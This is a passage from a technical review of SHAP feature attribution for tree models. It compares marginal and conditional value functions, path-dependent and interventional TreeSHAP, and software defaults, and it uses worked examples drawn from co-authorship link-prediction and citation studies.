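$$\text{marginal: }\ \phi_A=\tfrac12(0.5+0.5)=0.5,\quad \phi_B=\tfrac12(0+0)=0,$$

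$$\text{conditional: }\ \phi_A=\tfrac12(0.5+0.1)=0.3,\quad \phi_B=\tfrac12(0.4+0)=0.2.$$

B gets 40% of the credit under conditional SHAP, even though deleting its column would change no prediction. Across all pairs, conditional SHAP gives A and B global importances of 0.34 and 0.20, while marginal SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0. A reader of the conditional bar chart would probably conclude that the model uses both features.

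This does not break the dummy axiom from the first section, because that axiom is about $v$. Learning B raises $v_{\text{cond}}$ from 0.5 to 0.9, so B changes the value function even though $f$ does not depend on B.

With real data, too, conditional SHAP values can give credit to features the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the features to explain with conditional values, it still received credit, and the other features received less. In a similar test by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but the other seven had non-zero conditional values.

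### Predictions for pairs that cannot exist

Marginal SHAP has the opposite problem. Now let A mean "at least one shared co-author" and B mean "an Adamic-Adar score above zero". A and B are always equal, because the score is a sum of positive terms, one for each shared co-author. Suppose again that half of all pairs have both.

The model "A" and the model "A and B", which predicts 1 only if both features are true, give the same prediction for every real pair, so their results would be identical on any test set of real pairs. But for a pair with both features, the marginal SHAP values of A and B are 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. In the "A and B" model, knowing A alone leaves the average prediction at 0.5, since marginal SHAP fills in B as true only half the time. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, because the value of either feature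 determines the other.

The difference comes entirely from pairs that cannot exist. Let $c$ be a model's prediction for a pair with A but not B, and $d$ its prediction for a pair with B but not A. If the model is right about all the real pairs, the marginal values for a pair with both are

$$\phi_A=\frac{1+c-d}{4},\qquad \phi_B=\frac{1-c+d}{4}.$$

The numbers $c$ and $d$ never affect a real prediction or any measure of accuracy, but they alone determine how credit is divided between A and B. With $c=1$ and $d=0$, A gets all the credit, and with $c=0$ and $d=1$, B does. In a random forest, $c$ and $d$ depend on which of the two features the trees happened to split on.

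With full network scores, such pairs can make up most of the calculation. The pair in the earlier table of scores had two shared co-authors and an Adamic-Adar score of 1.06. To find $v(S)$ when only that score is known, marginal SHAP keeps the 1.06 and copies the number of shared co-authors from other pairs. If 95% of those pairs have none, then 95% of the rows combine no shared co-authors with a positive Adamic-Adar score. The trees still return a prediction for these rows, because every combination of values leads to some leaf. Rozenfeld gives the everyday example of someone under 16 holding a driver's licence.

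*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* points out that a model can match the true function wherever there are data and still have drastically different marginal values. The 2023 paper also describes how researchers exploited this. They took models that relied solely on sensitive features such as race and changed the predictions only for unrealistic inputs. The marginal values then gave those features no credit. Deliberate manipulation is unlikely in bibliometrics, but an ordinary training algorithm can also produce arbitrary predictions where it has no data.

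The marginal version can fill in missing values in two ways. Copying them together from one real row at a time preserves the links among the missing features, while drawing each feature separately also breaks those links. Sundararajan and Najmi use the "A and B" model to show that this choice matters. With separate draws, the average prediction is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so each feature gets 0.375 instead of 0.25. In this debate, as in the formula above, "marginal" means copying the missing values together.

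### The case for describing the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values with an argument about causes. They want to know how far each input is responsible for an algorithm's output, so they treat the inputs as causes and the output as the effect. They then borrow a principle from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: to find the effect of a cause, ask what happens when someone sets it, which can differ from what one would expect after observing it. Finally, setting one input of a program leaves the other inputs alone, so they should keep their usual distribution. In Pearl's notation, where $do$ marks a value that someone has set,

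$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function.

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation is better than the conditional definition it was meant to approximate. They therefore warn against changing the software to estimate the conditional version more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from the axioms. They argue that people care about the model $f$'s properties, so a feature that $f$ ignores should get zero. They recommend Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a single reference case. Averaging the results over many reference cases gives marginal SHAP. A single reference can suit some questions better, since a feature gets no credit if the reference has the same value as the case. To explain a rejected grant application, for example,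 one could choose a reference applicant of the same career age, so that career age gets no credit.

They also report that conditional values fail to add up across models, but the values do add up if the feature list and the data stay the same for every tree. A failure would be a serious problem for tree ensembles, where software adds up the values for each tree. In their example, a feature $y$ gets 22.5 in the model $y^2$ and 0 in the model $x$, but 13.25 in the model $y^2+x$. However, the 22.5 comes from treating $y$ as the only feature in the first model. If $x$ and $y$ both count as features in every model, $y$ gets 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which sum to 13.25.

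Sundararajan and Najmi disagree with Janzing and colleagues about symmetry. Suppose a model adds up two independent yes/no features, one true for 10% of researchers and the other for 50%. For someone with both, the rarer feature gets 0.9 and the more common one 0.5, although the model weights them equally. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer feature's value is further from its average, so it explains more of the gap between this prediction and the average one. Their reply seems right for SHAP, which is designed to divide exactly that gap. But a rare prize can then get more credit than a common grant in a model that gives them equal weight.

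Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional SHAP values on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone movement data. The marginal values had smaller errors, but they defined a feature's correct value as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is what marginal SHAP gives for any linear model. The test therefore measures how far conditional values depart from that definition, but doesn't establish that the definition is right.

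### An intervention on the inputs, not on the world

Many researchers call marginal SHAP "interventional" because of its link to Pearl's notation. The intervention changes only the numbers entered into the algorithm. Janzing and colleagues distinguish these numbers from the true features of a person or object, and their argument applies only to the numbers. They state that the outcome in the real world may even cause the features.

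Leaving a feature out is different from changing a real network, where one new co-authorship can alter several features at once. In the pair with 4 and 5 co-authors, two of them shared, the first author might publish with one of the second author's other co-authors. The number of shared co-authors would then rise from 2 to 3, the Jaccard coefficient from 0.29 to 0.43 and preferential attachment from 20 to 25. If the new shared co-author has four co-authors in all, the Adamic-Adar score would rise from 1.06 to 1.78. The new co-author might also introduce the two authors to each other, which could change their actual chance of working together.

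Marginal SHAP changes one feature at a time and records what the model predicts. Sarpong and Commey recommend it for causal reasoning, implicitly assuming that each feature can change independently. But adding a shared co-author also changes the Adamic-Adar score. Even when a feature can change separately, as topic similarity can, marginal SHAP measures only its effect on the prediction. Describing the method as "interventional" in a methods section therefore does not support a claim that a feature drives collaboration.

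### The case for respecting the data

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead treat $v(S)$ as the best estimate of the model's prediction that someone could make knowing only the features in $S$. Under squared error, the best estimate is the conditional expectation of the prediction given those features. In the 90% example, someone who learns that a pair has a high Adamic-Adar score should expect a prediction of 0.9, since a guess of 0.5 would ignore the score. Because features in observational data are very rarely independent, Aas and colleagues regard marginal sampling as an approximation that can give very wrong explanations.

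They tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional values exactly. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their conditional methods beat the marginal one once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured errors against the conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues had measured errors in their linear test against the marginal values, so neither experiment could have settled which definition to prefer.

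In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) also argue against using unrealistic inputs, which lie outside the data manifold (the region of feature combinations that real cases occupy). They argue that such inputs can produce incorrect explanations, make explanations unintelligible when there are many features, and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

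Conditional SHAP's tendency to credit unused features, though a source of complaint, may be useful in an audit. Suppose a grant model has no gender column but uses career breaks, which are more common among women. Marginal SHAP would give gender zero credit, correctly reflecting that it is not an input. Conditional SHAP would give it some credit, which might alert an auditor to a problem. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible use of conditional values, although they point out that checking which inputs correlate with gender could also reveal the problem. Their BMI example shows a drawback of conditional values: adding an unused feature to the list changes the credit of all the others.

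One compromise is to relax the requirement that unused features get zero credit. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes that a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it. B could then get some credit in the 90% example, because B is informative about A. But readers could no longer infer from a feature's credit that the model uses it.

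Conditional values are difficult to estimate in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi show that exact matching fails when each of a case's values is unique in the data, as a score with many decimals may well be. Matching on any one feature then leaves only that case. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole gap, so all the features get equal credit. In a model with 18 features, each would get one eighteenth of the credit, whatever the model had learned.

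Software therefore has to count near matches as well. Aas and colleagues weight each training case by its closeness to the case being explained, and a bandwidth sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. As the bandwidth grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into marginal SHAP, so a conditional value depends partly on a tuning choice. In their experiments, weighting worked well when only a few features were known, and fitting a normal distribution worked better when more were known. For network scores, though, a normal distribution would generate fractional or negative numbers of shared co-authors, which are the kind of impossible cases that conditional SHAP is meant to avoid.

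Frye and colleagues offer two alternatives, a generative model that produces realistic values for the missing features and a model that learns $v(S)$ directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and explores using models pretrained on tabular data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) develops statistical inference for conditional importance, but its framework assumes continuous features with a joint density. Counts of shared co-authors and scores that are exactly zero for many pairs do not fit that assumption.

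### True to the model or true to the data?

In reply to both camps, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the question. They call marginal values "true to the model" because these show which inputs the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because these spread credit across features that carry the same information.

Their example of a question about a model is a loan decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The applicant's predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value,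 so the marginal ranking always puts the most effective change first. The example is still fair, because an applicant who wants a different prediction from this model needs to know about its inputs.

Their example of a question about the world is more informative because the genes that matter are known independently of the model. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the list. When the lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one, conditional SHAP can assign some credit to the dropped gene.

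Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, and ranked the genes by marginal SHAP values. They report that this found the true genes about as well as conditional values did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

The articles on science often merge two questions that this distinction separates. One is about the model: whether the forest used the Adamic-Adar score, which marginal values can show. The other is whether the score is informative about who will collaborate. That is a question about the data, and conditional values come closer to answering it if the model is accurate and the estimates are good. Mosallaie and colleagues mostly draw conclusions about researchers, so conditional values might have suited them better.

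Rozenfeld rejects this division of labour and argues that the conditional version is unsound for any purpose when features are correlated. The argument is easiest to follow in the 90% example. If A comes first, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. If B comes first, B gets 0.4 and A gets 0.1. Rozenfeld shows that the first split would be correct if A influenced B, and the second if B influenced A. Conditional SHAP averages the two, as if each feature caused the other, when all the data contain is a correlation. (Causal Shapley values replace these assumptions with a causal diagram, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) finds that they equal marginal values when two features are related only through a common cause.)

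The argument succeeds if an explanation has to be causal, which Rozenfeld assumes. Aas and colleagues do not need that assumption. On their reading, B gets credit because it helps someone guess the prediction, whether or not B influences anything. The argument does rule out reading a conditional value as the effect of changing an input.

Rozenfeld also describes the problems with marginal values as practical ones, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and expects at least partial remedies. That is reasonable for rare feature combinations, where more data would help, but less convincing for impossible ones. For example, two researchers with no shared co-authors cannot have a positive Adamic-Adar score, so there is no correct prediction for that combination that more data could reveal.

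### What to report

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey suggest marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. They also suggest discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. Network scores are a clear example of structural correlation.

They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The items that matter most here are the background data, the value function and the known problems that apply to the study. Others include the output explained (such as a probability or log-odds), how the researchers defined and grouped the features, and whether a chart shows signed or absolute values. The checklist is not an agreed standard, but most items take a sentence or two to satisfy.

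Naming the software does not identify the value function, because TreeSHAP can compute marginal values but also has a path-dependent version. According to Aas and colleagues, the path-dependent version accounts for only some of the dependence between features.

In a worked example, Sarpong and Commey report marginal SHAP values for a credit model's predicted probability of default, using 1,000 reference cases. They conclude that marginal SHAP gives too little credit to the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio, because the two have a correlation of 0.71. The correlation alone does not support that conclusion. In the 90% example, the marginal and conditional versions both assign A and B a combined 0.5 and differ only in how they divide it.

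A collaboration study could cover the main points in a few lines: "We computed marginal SHAP values for the random forest's predicted probability, using 1,000 random training pairs as background. Six features measure shared co-authors and depend on one another by definition, so the calculation includes impossible pairs." It could also count how many of the filled-in rows break a known rule, such as a positive Adamic-Adar score with no shared co-authors. If most do, the split of credit among those six features depends mainly on predictions that cannot be checked against data.

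## How TreeSHAP computes the values from the trees

Even with a single trained model, applying the Shapley formula directly to the 18 features of the cancer-research study requires 262,144 values of $v(S)$ for each pair of authors. Trees require less computation because each case reaches a leaf through a short series of splits, and only the features in those splits matter there. Lundberg and colleagues used this in 2018 to build TreeSHAP. Their original algorithm is the path-dependent version. A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal SHAP from background data. When features are correlated, the two versions can rank the inputs of the same model differently, and which one a study uses often depends on whether the researchers passed a background dataset to the software.

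### Following the branches

To find $v(S)$, path-dependent TreeSHAP sends the case down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the case. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went down it. The trained model already stores the number of training cases that reached each node, so the method needs no other data.

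In the last section's example, A (many shared co-authors) and B (a high Adamic-Adar score) are each true for half of all pairs, and they have the same value for 90% of pairs. A model that predicts 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise can be written as a tree that splits on A first and then, where A is true, on B. Half of the training pairs go down the branch where A is true, and 90% of those continue to the leaf that predicts 1.

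For a pair with both features, the algorithm finds four values:

- With nothing known, it averages at both splits and gets $0.5\times0.9=0.45$.
- With A known, it follows the A branch and averages only at B, which gives 0.9.
- With B known, it averages at A. Half the weight goes to the leaf for pairs without A, which predicts 0, and half goes to the leaf that predicts 1, so the result is 0.5.
- With both known, it gets 1.

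Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.45+0.5)=0.475,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(0.05+0.1)=0.075.$$

With two features this takes four trips down the tree. With 18 it would take 262,144, so the fast algorithm works leaf by leaf instead. For a given leaf, let $c$ be its prediction. For each feature $j$ on the path to it, let $o_j$ be 1 if the case passes every split on $j$ and 0 if it fails one. Let $z_j$ be the product of the training shares at those same splits. The leaf then contributes

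$$c\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\notin S}z_j$$

to $v(S)$, where both products cover only the features on the path. A leaf six splits deep involves at most six features, however many the model has.

The Shapley weights depend only on how many features are known, so the algorithm can keep one running total for each number of known features. These totals are the coefficients of a polynomial with one factor, $z_j+o_jy$, for each feature on the path. For the leaf that predicts 1, the polynomial is

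$$(0.5+y)(0.9+y)=0.45+1.4y+y^2.$$

The 1.4 is the sum of 0.9, for when only A is known, and 0.5, for when only B is known. To get A's SHAP value, the algorithm removes A's factor, which leaves $0.9+y$. It then weights the coefficients 0.9 and 1 by one half each, adds them to get 0.95, and multiplies by $c(o_A-z_A)=0.5$. The result is $0.5\times0.95=0.475$, as before.

For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, a maximum depth of $D$ and $M$ features, TreeSHAP reduces the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. With 18 features and a depth of 10, $2^M$ is 262,144 and $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues could explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made the path-dependent calculation between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster on ordinary processors. XGBoost's developers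 merged the *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* code for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent values, so its users will get the speed-up too.

### Comparing a case with background cases

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the case being explained with one background case at a time. It takes the values of missing features from the background case, as in Baseline Shapley, and averages the results over the whole background sample.

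At any split where the two cases go the same way, it makes no difference whether the feature is known. Where they part, one branch is open only if the feature is known and the other only if it is missing. Each leaf therefore has a list of $a$ features that must be known to reach it and $b$ features that must be missing. If the leaf predicts $c$, each feature on the first list gains

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!},$$

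and each feature on the second list loses $c\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. The fraction in the display is the share of orders in which the feature arrives last among those that must be known and before all of those that must be missing. No list of subsets is necessary.

In the example, 45% of background pairs have neither feature. When the pair with both features is compared with one of these, A and B are both needed to reach the leaf that predicts 1, so $a=2$, $b=0$ and each feature gets 0.5. Another 5% of background pairs have only B, so A gets the full 1, and 5% have only A, so B gets the full 1. The remaining 45% have both features, so neither feature gets any credit. A's average is $0.45\times0.5+0.05\times1=0.275$, and so is B's.

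Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, gave the first detailed proof that this procedure returns the right values. They also showed that any number of features that never make a difference can be left out of the calculation without changing the values of the others.

The running time is of the order of $TL$ times the number of background cases, so analysts usually keep the background sample small, which makes the values noisy. In the example, A and B have equal values, but with 100 random background pairs the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.03. Rare features are a bigger problem, because if only 1% of the pairs in a network share a co-author, a random background sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such pair.

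### Two trees for one function

The same "A and B" model can also be a tree that splits on B first, with identical predictions for every input. By symmetry, the two top splits are equally good by Gini impurity, so the training algorithm could choose either. But path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the two trees different explanations, with the SHAP values of A and B swapped.

| Pair with both features | $\phi_A$ | $\phi_B$ |
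|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on A first | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on B first | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Average of the two trees | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The global ranking also swaps. Over all pairs, the tree that splits on A first gives A and B global importances of 0.35 and 0.17, and the other tree gives them 0.17 and 0.35. Marginal SHAP gives each feature 0.25.

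The reason is that the algorithm accounts for what the upper feature reveals about the lower one, but not the reverse. In the first tree, when A is known, it averages B within the A branch and gets $v(\{A\}) = 0.9$, the conditional answer. When B is known, it averages A over all pairs and gets $v(\{B\}) = 0.5$, the marginal answer.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that path-dependent values in general estimate neither the marginal nor the conditional version, even with very large datasets. If the features are independent, path-dependent values do match marginal values computed from the training data. In their example, two trees with numerical features $X_1$ and $X_2$ compute the same function, and their top splits leave similar impurities (about 0.319 and 0.317). For at least 27% of the data, the path-dependent values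 rank a different feature first in each tree. Calculated from the article's numbers, the path-dependent values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ for those cases are −0.49 and −0.25 in one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. The marginal values are about −0.40 and −0.35 in both trees.

A redundant split can also change the values. Suppose the model's output depends only on A, but the tree splits on B first and then on A in both branches. A random forest can easily grow such a tree, because the features sampled for the top split may not include A. For a pair with both features, path-dependent TreeSHAP then gives A and B values of 0.3 and 0.2, which are the conditional values from the last section. If the tree splits only on A, it gives 0.5 and 0, which are the marginal values. So whether path-dependent TreeSHAP gives zero credit to a feature with no effect on the output depends on how the tree is structured.

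Averaging across trees partly reduces these errors in a forest. In the "A and B" example, they cancel if half the trees split on A first and half on B first, but this depends on the example's symmetry. Errors cancel less in boosting without random sampling, because a feature with a small advantage can be chosen for the top split in tree after tree.

For CatBoost, the library behind Ha's citation model, Filom and colleagues developed an algorithm that can compute marginal values based on the whole training set, with no separate background sample. CatBoost's trees use the same feature and threshold for every split at a given depth, so they sort the training cases into every combination of answers. The algorithm uses the number of cases in each combination. A tree of this kind would record how many pairs without A have B, which the trees above do not.

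Lundberg and colleagues designed path-dependent TreeSHAP to estimate conditional values. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) tested how well it does so in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. They trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated cases with five normally distributed features, each pair of which had a correlation of 0.7. Because they knew the distribution, they could closely approximate the true conditional values by simulation. TreeSHAP's errors, each divided by the size of the true value and summed over the five features, averaged 3.31, or about 66% per feature. The sum was 0.90 for an estimator of their own.

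TreeSHAP ranked the features more accurately than it estimated their values. When picking the features with the three highest and three lowest values, it was right 86% of the time, against 94% for the proposed estimator. Choosing three of five features at random would be right 60% of the time. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent and fell behind as the correlation rose. This comparison treats conditional values as the truth, so it doesn't measure how far the path-dependent values are from marginal ones.

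Their estimator, called Leaf, takes the training cases that satisfy a leaf's conditions on the known features and counts how many land in that leaf. It is a clear improvement, but its values still depend on the tree. For the tree that splits on A first, the published formula gives A about 0.40 and B about 0.15, when each should get 0.275. The researchers also have an estimator for categorical features that counts matching cases directly and would get this example right. Leaf is also slower than TreeSHAP, taking 64 seconds rather than 3.3 to explain 1,000 cases from a census dataset.

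### Do later splits get more credit?

Wang, Mao and colleagues at Amazon write in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance* that when features are highly correlated, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives larger contributions to features that a tree splits on later. But in the "A and B" tree, TreeSHAP gives 0.475 to the feature at the top and 0.075 to the one below, so readers can't treat the pattern as a rule and correct for it.

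The claim can also be correct. Suppose A adds 1 to a score and B subtracts 1, as can happen in a boosted model, and the tree splits on A first and then on B in both branches. For a pair with A but not B, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives A 0.3 and B 0.7, and the global importances are 0.30 and 0.34. Marginal SHAP gives each feature 0.5, both for this pair and globally. When A is known to be true, B is probably true as well, and its negative effect cancels most of A's positive one. In the "A and B" model, the two features push the prediction the same way, so A gets extra credit instead. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the features combine and how they are correlated, not just on the order of the splits.

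Wang and colleagues trained an ensemble of LightGBM models to predict which employees would leave a company, using 1,470 records and 52 features. Satisfaction with the work environment ranked third in interventional SHAP but 27th in the path-dependent version, where three job roles ranked in the top ten. They argue that the path-dependent version shifted credit from satisfaction to the job roles, which appear in later splits, because the features are correlated. Their data do not support this explanation either, since the correlations in their table are 0.013, 0.013 and 0.011, far too small to shift that much credit.

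Job level and monthly income, which have a correlation of 0.95 in the same dataset, are a better candidate. Path-dependent SHAP ranked job level fourth and income outside the top ten, while interventional SHAP ranked income first and job level outside the top ten. The article does not report which of the two the trees tended to split on first.

Wang and colleagues recommend choosing whichever SHAP version agrees better with permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature's values. They treat the permutation ranking as the ground truth. Its top ten features include four of the interventional top ten and three of the path-dependent top ten, a difference too small to decide between them. The employee number ranks tenth in permutation importance, which also casts doubt on using that ranking as the ground truth.

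The claim may come partly from an older method by Ando Saabas, which does favour later splits in some cases. It follows a case down its path and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split, so it uses only one order of the features. In the second fever-and-cough tree from the first section, which splits on cough first, it gives 25 points to cough and 40 to fever, while the Shapley values are 35 for cough and 30 for fever. The SHAP package offers this method as an "approximate" option, and its documentation warns that the method puts too much weight on lower splits.

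### Credit for features that fit only noise

Apart from any effect of correlation, a feature with many distinct values, such as an employee number, can look important because it gives a tree many places to split, and some of those splits will separate the training cases well by luck. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, shows that this inflates SHAP importance when researchers compute it on the forest's training data.

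Loecher simulated 120 cases with a yes/no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first test, none of the features was related to the outcome, so all five should have had similar importance. Over 100 repetitions with forests of 400 trees, features with more distinct values had higher global importance. In another test, only the two-category feature affected the outcome, raising the chance of a positive result from 35% to 65%, but the irrelevant features still received enough credit to distort the ranking. The same problem appeared in a forest trained on *Titanic* passenger data, where the identification number had the second-largest SHAP value for one passenger, well ahead of ticket class.

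The proposed correction compares SHAP values from two forests:

1. Split the data in half and train a separate forest on each half.
2. Compute SHAP values for the cases in one half, using both forests. One set comes from the forest that trained on those cases, and the other from the forest that never saw them.
3. For each feature, fit a straight line that predicts the second set from the first.
4. Multiply the feature's original SHAP values by the slope of that line.

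If a feature reflects a real pattern, both forests should find it and the two sets of values should agree. If the first forest fitted noise, the slope should be near zero, and the correction removes most of the feature's credit. In one simulation, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-sample values for the useful feature and no more than 5% for the others. A variant that needs only one forest uses the cases left out of each tree's bootstrap sample.

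Loecher then tried to pick out five useful features from 50. The AUC was 0.66 with the original SHAP importances, 0.73 with SHAP values computed only on left-out cases, and 0.89 with the corrected values. Computing SHAP on unseen data therefore helps but does not solve the problem, because the trees still contain splits that fit the training data by chance. The test probably overstates the benefit of the correction, because all five useful features came from the ten with the fewest distinct values, which favors any method that takes credit away from features with many values.

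Network scores also differ in how many distinct values they take. The number of shared co-authors is a small whole number, while the Adamic-Adar index can take a different value for almost every pair with shared co-authors. On training data, the index could rank higher partly because it offers more places to split. Loecher's simulated features were independent, so the simulations don't show how large this effect would be for two scores that are almost copies of each other.

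Loecher points out that a large SHAP value for the identification number is a bias only if the goal is to learn about the world. The value describes the model correctly, because the forest uses that number.

### What the software does by default

Few researchers write their own TreeSHAP, so most of these choices follow the SHAP package's defaults. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the default has been "auto", which selects the algorithm based on whether background data is supplied.

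| Model | No background data | Background data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (scikit-learn) | Path-dependent, in probability | Interventional, in probability |
| XGBoost or LightGBM | Path-dependent, in log-odds | Interventional, in log-odds |

The algorithm is harder to identify in articles that used earlier versions of the package. According to the older SHAP documentation, "interventional" was the default, but the package used the path-dependent version when the user supplied no data. A researcher who copied the name of the default into a methods section could have reported the wrong algorithm. Units sometimes help, because a boosted model's SHAP values can be in probability units only if they are interventional, whereas log-odds values could come from either version. The package's built-in check that the SHAP values sum to the prediction does not distinguish the two versions,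 because both pass.

SHAP's guide to the tree explainer suggests using 100 to 1,000 background cases, but according to SHAP's page on the class that handles ordinary background tables, the class keeps a random 100 unless the user raises the limit. In May 2024, a user on GitHub complained that the tree explainer cut the background data to 100 rows whatever they tried. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, began to log a message when this happens, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Someone who supplied 10,000 pairs to an earlier version could easily believe that the calculation used them all.

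Other packages set their own defaults, such as path-dependent mode in shapiq. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) write in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that the Shapley values for even a single model are "far from unique", because both theory and implementation affect them.

A methods section should therefore state the package and version, whether the values are path-dependent or interventional, and whether they explain training cases or unseen ones. For interventional values, it should also state the source of the background cases and how many the software actually used.

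The source of the background matters most when researchers have rebalanced their data, as Mosallaie and colleagues did. Path-dependent TreeSHAP takes its averages from the training data, so it would explain why a pair's prediction differs from a baseline of about 50%. New collaborations are rare in the real network, so nearly every pair's chance of collaborating is far below that. An interventional analysis could use a random sample of real pairs as its background, and the SHAP values would explain why a pair's prediction differs from the average for those pairs.

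## Near-duplicate measures and the sharing of credit

Two teams can explain the same kind of model with the same SHAP settings and still publish different rankings because one team included six versions of a measure and the other included one. Researchers can often tell from the formulas, before collecting any data, that such versions overlap.

### Overlap in the formulas

Suppose two researchers have $a$ and $b$ co-authors and share $m$ of them, so that $m$ is their number of common neighbours. The Jaccard coefficient is $m/(a+b-m)$, the Sørensen index is $2m/(a+b)$, and the hub promoted index is $m/\min(a,b)$. The Adamic-Adar index is $m$ times an average weight. If the shared co-authors have between 5 and 50 co-authors each, that weight is between 0.26 and 0.62, so the index depends mostly on $m$. *Uncovering missing links with cold ends* (2011) compares ten simple scores. All except preferential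 attachment use the common neighbours, and six of them differ from one another only in the denominator.

Some of these scores give a tree exactly the same possible splits. If $J$ is the Jaccard coefficient, the Sørensen index is $2J/(1+J)$, which rises whenever $J$ rises. The two scores therefore rank all pairs identically, as Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*. Adding the Sørensen index to a model that already has the Jaccard coefficient gives the trees no new splits.

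Attribute features overlap mainly because they accumulate. Suppose a researcher publishes $p$ papers a year and each paper gains $c$ citations a year. After $t$ years, the researcher has $pt$ papers and about $pct^2/2$ citations. The number of papers at least $s$ years old is $p(t-s)$, and each of them has at least $cs$ citations. The h-index is the point where these two numbers are equal, which gives

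$$h\approx\frac{pc}{p+c}\,t.$$

A researcher who publishes four papers a year, each cited twice a year, has 40 papers, 400 citations and an h-index of about 13 after ten years. After twenty years, the researcher has 80 papers, 1,600 citations and an h-index of about 27. All three measures have risen even though the researcher's pace of work hasn't changed. In a dataset that mixes junior and senior researchers, career age alone makes these measures correlate.

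The line between attribute and structural features is blurred as well. A paper with $n$ authors can add up to $n-1$ co-authors to each author's network, so degree tends to grow with publications. In the cancer-research study, Mosallaie and colleagues classify the sum and difference of two authors' degree centralities as attribute features and preferential attachment as a structural one. But the product of two numbers follows from their sum and difference:

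$$ab=\frac{(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

For the pair with 4 and 5 co-authors, this is $(81-1)/4=20$, which matches the preferential attachment score in the earlier table. The two "attribute" features therefore determine the "structural" one, up to a constant factor if the program divides degree by its largest possible value.

### Measured correlations

In *A multilevel meta-analysis of studies reporting correlations between the h index*, Bornmann, Mutz and colleagues (2011) combined 135 correlations between the h-index and 37 of its variants from 32 studies. The average correlation was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the statistical model. They conclude that most of the variants are redundant with the h-index, although the correlations differed significantly between studies and were lower for two variants, the MII and the m index. The 32 indices in the award study therefore contain much less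 information than 32 independent measures would.

Centrality measures overlap less uniformly. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, calculated 16 of them in 80 real networks. They compared each pair of measures with Kendall's tau, the share of node pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. All 120 correlations were positive, and they averaged about 0.55. Without ties, two measures with that correlation rank about 78% of node pairs in the same order.

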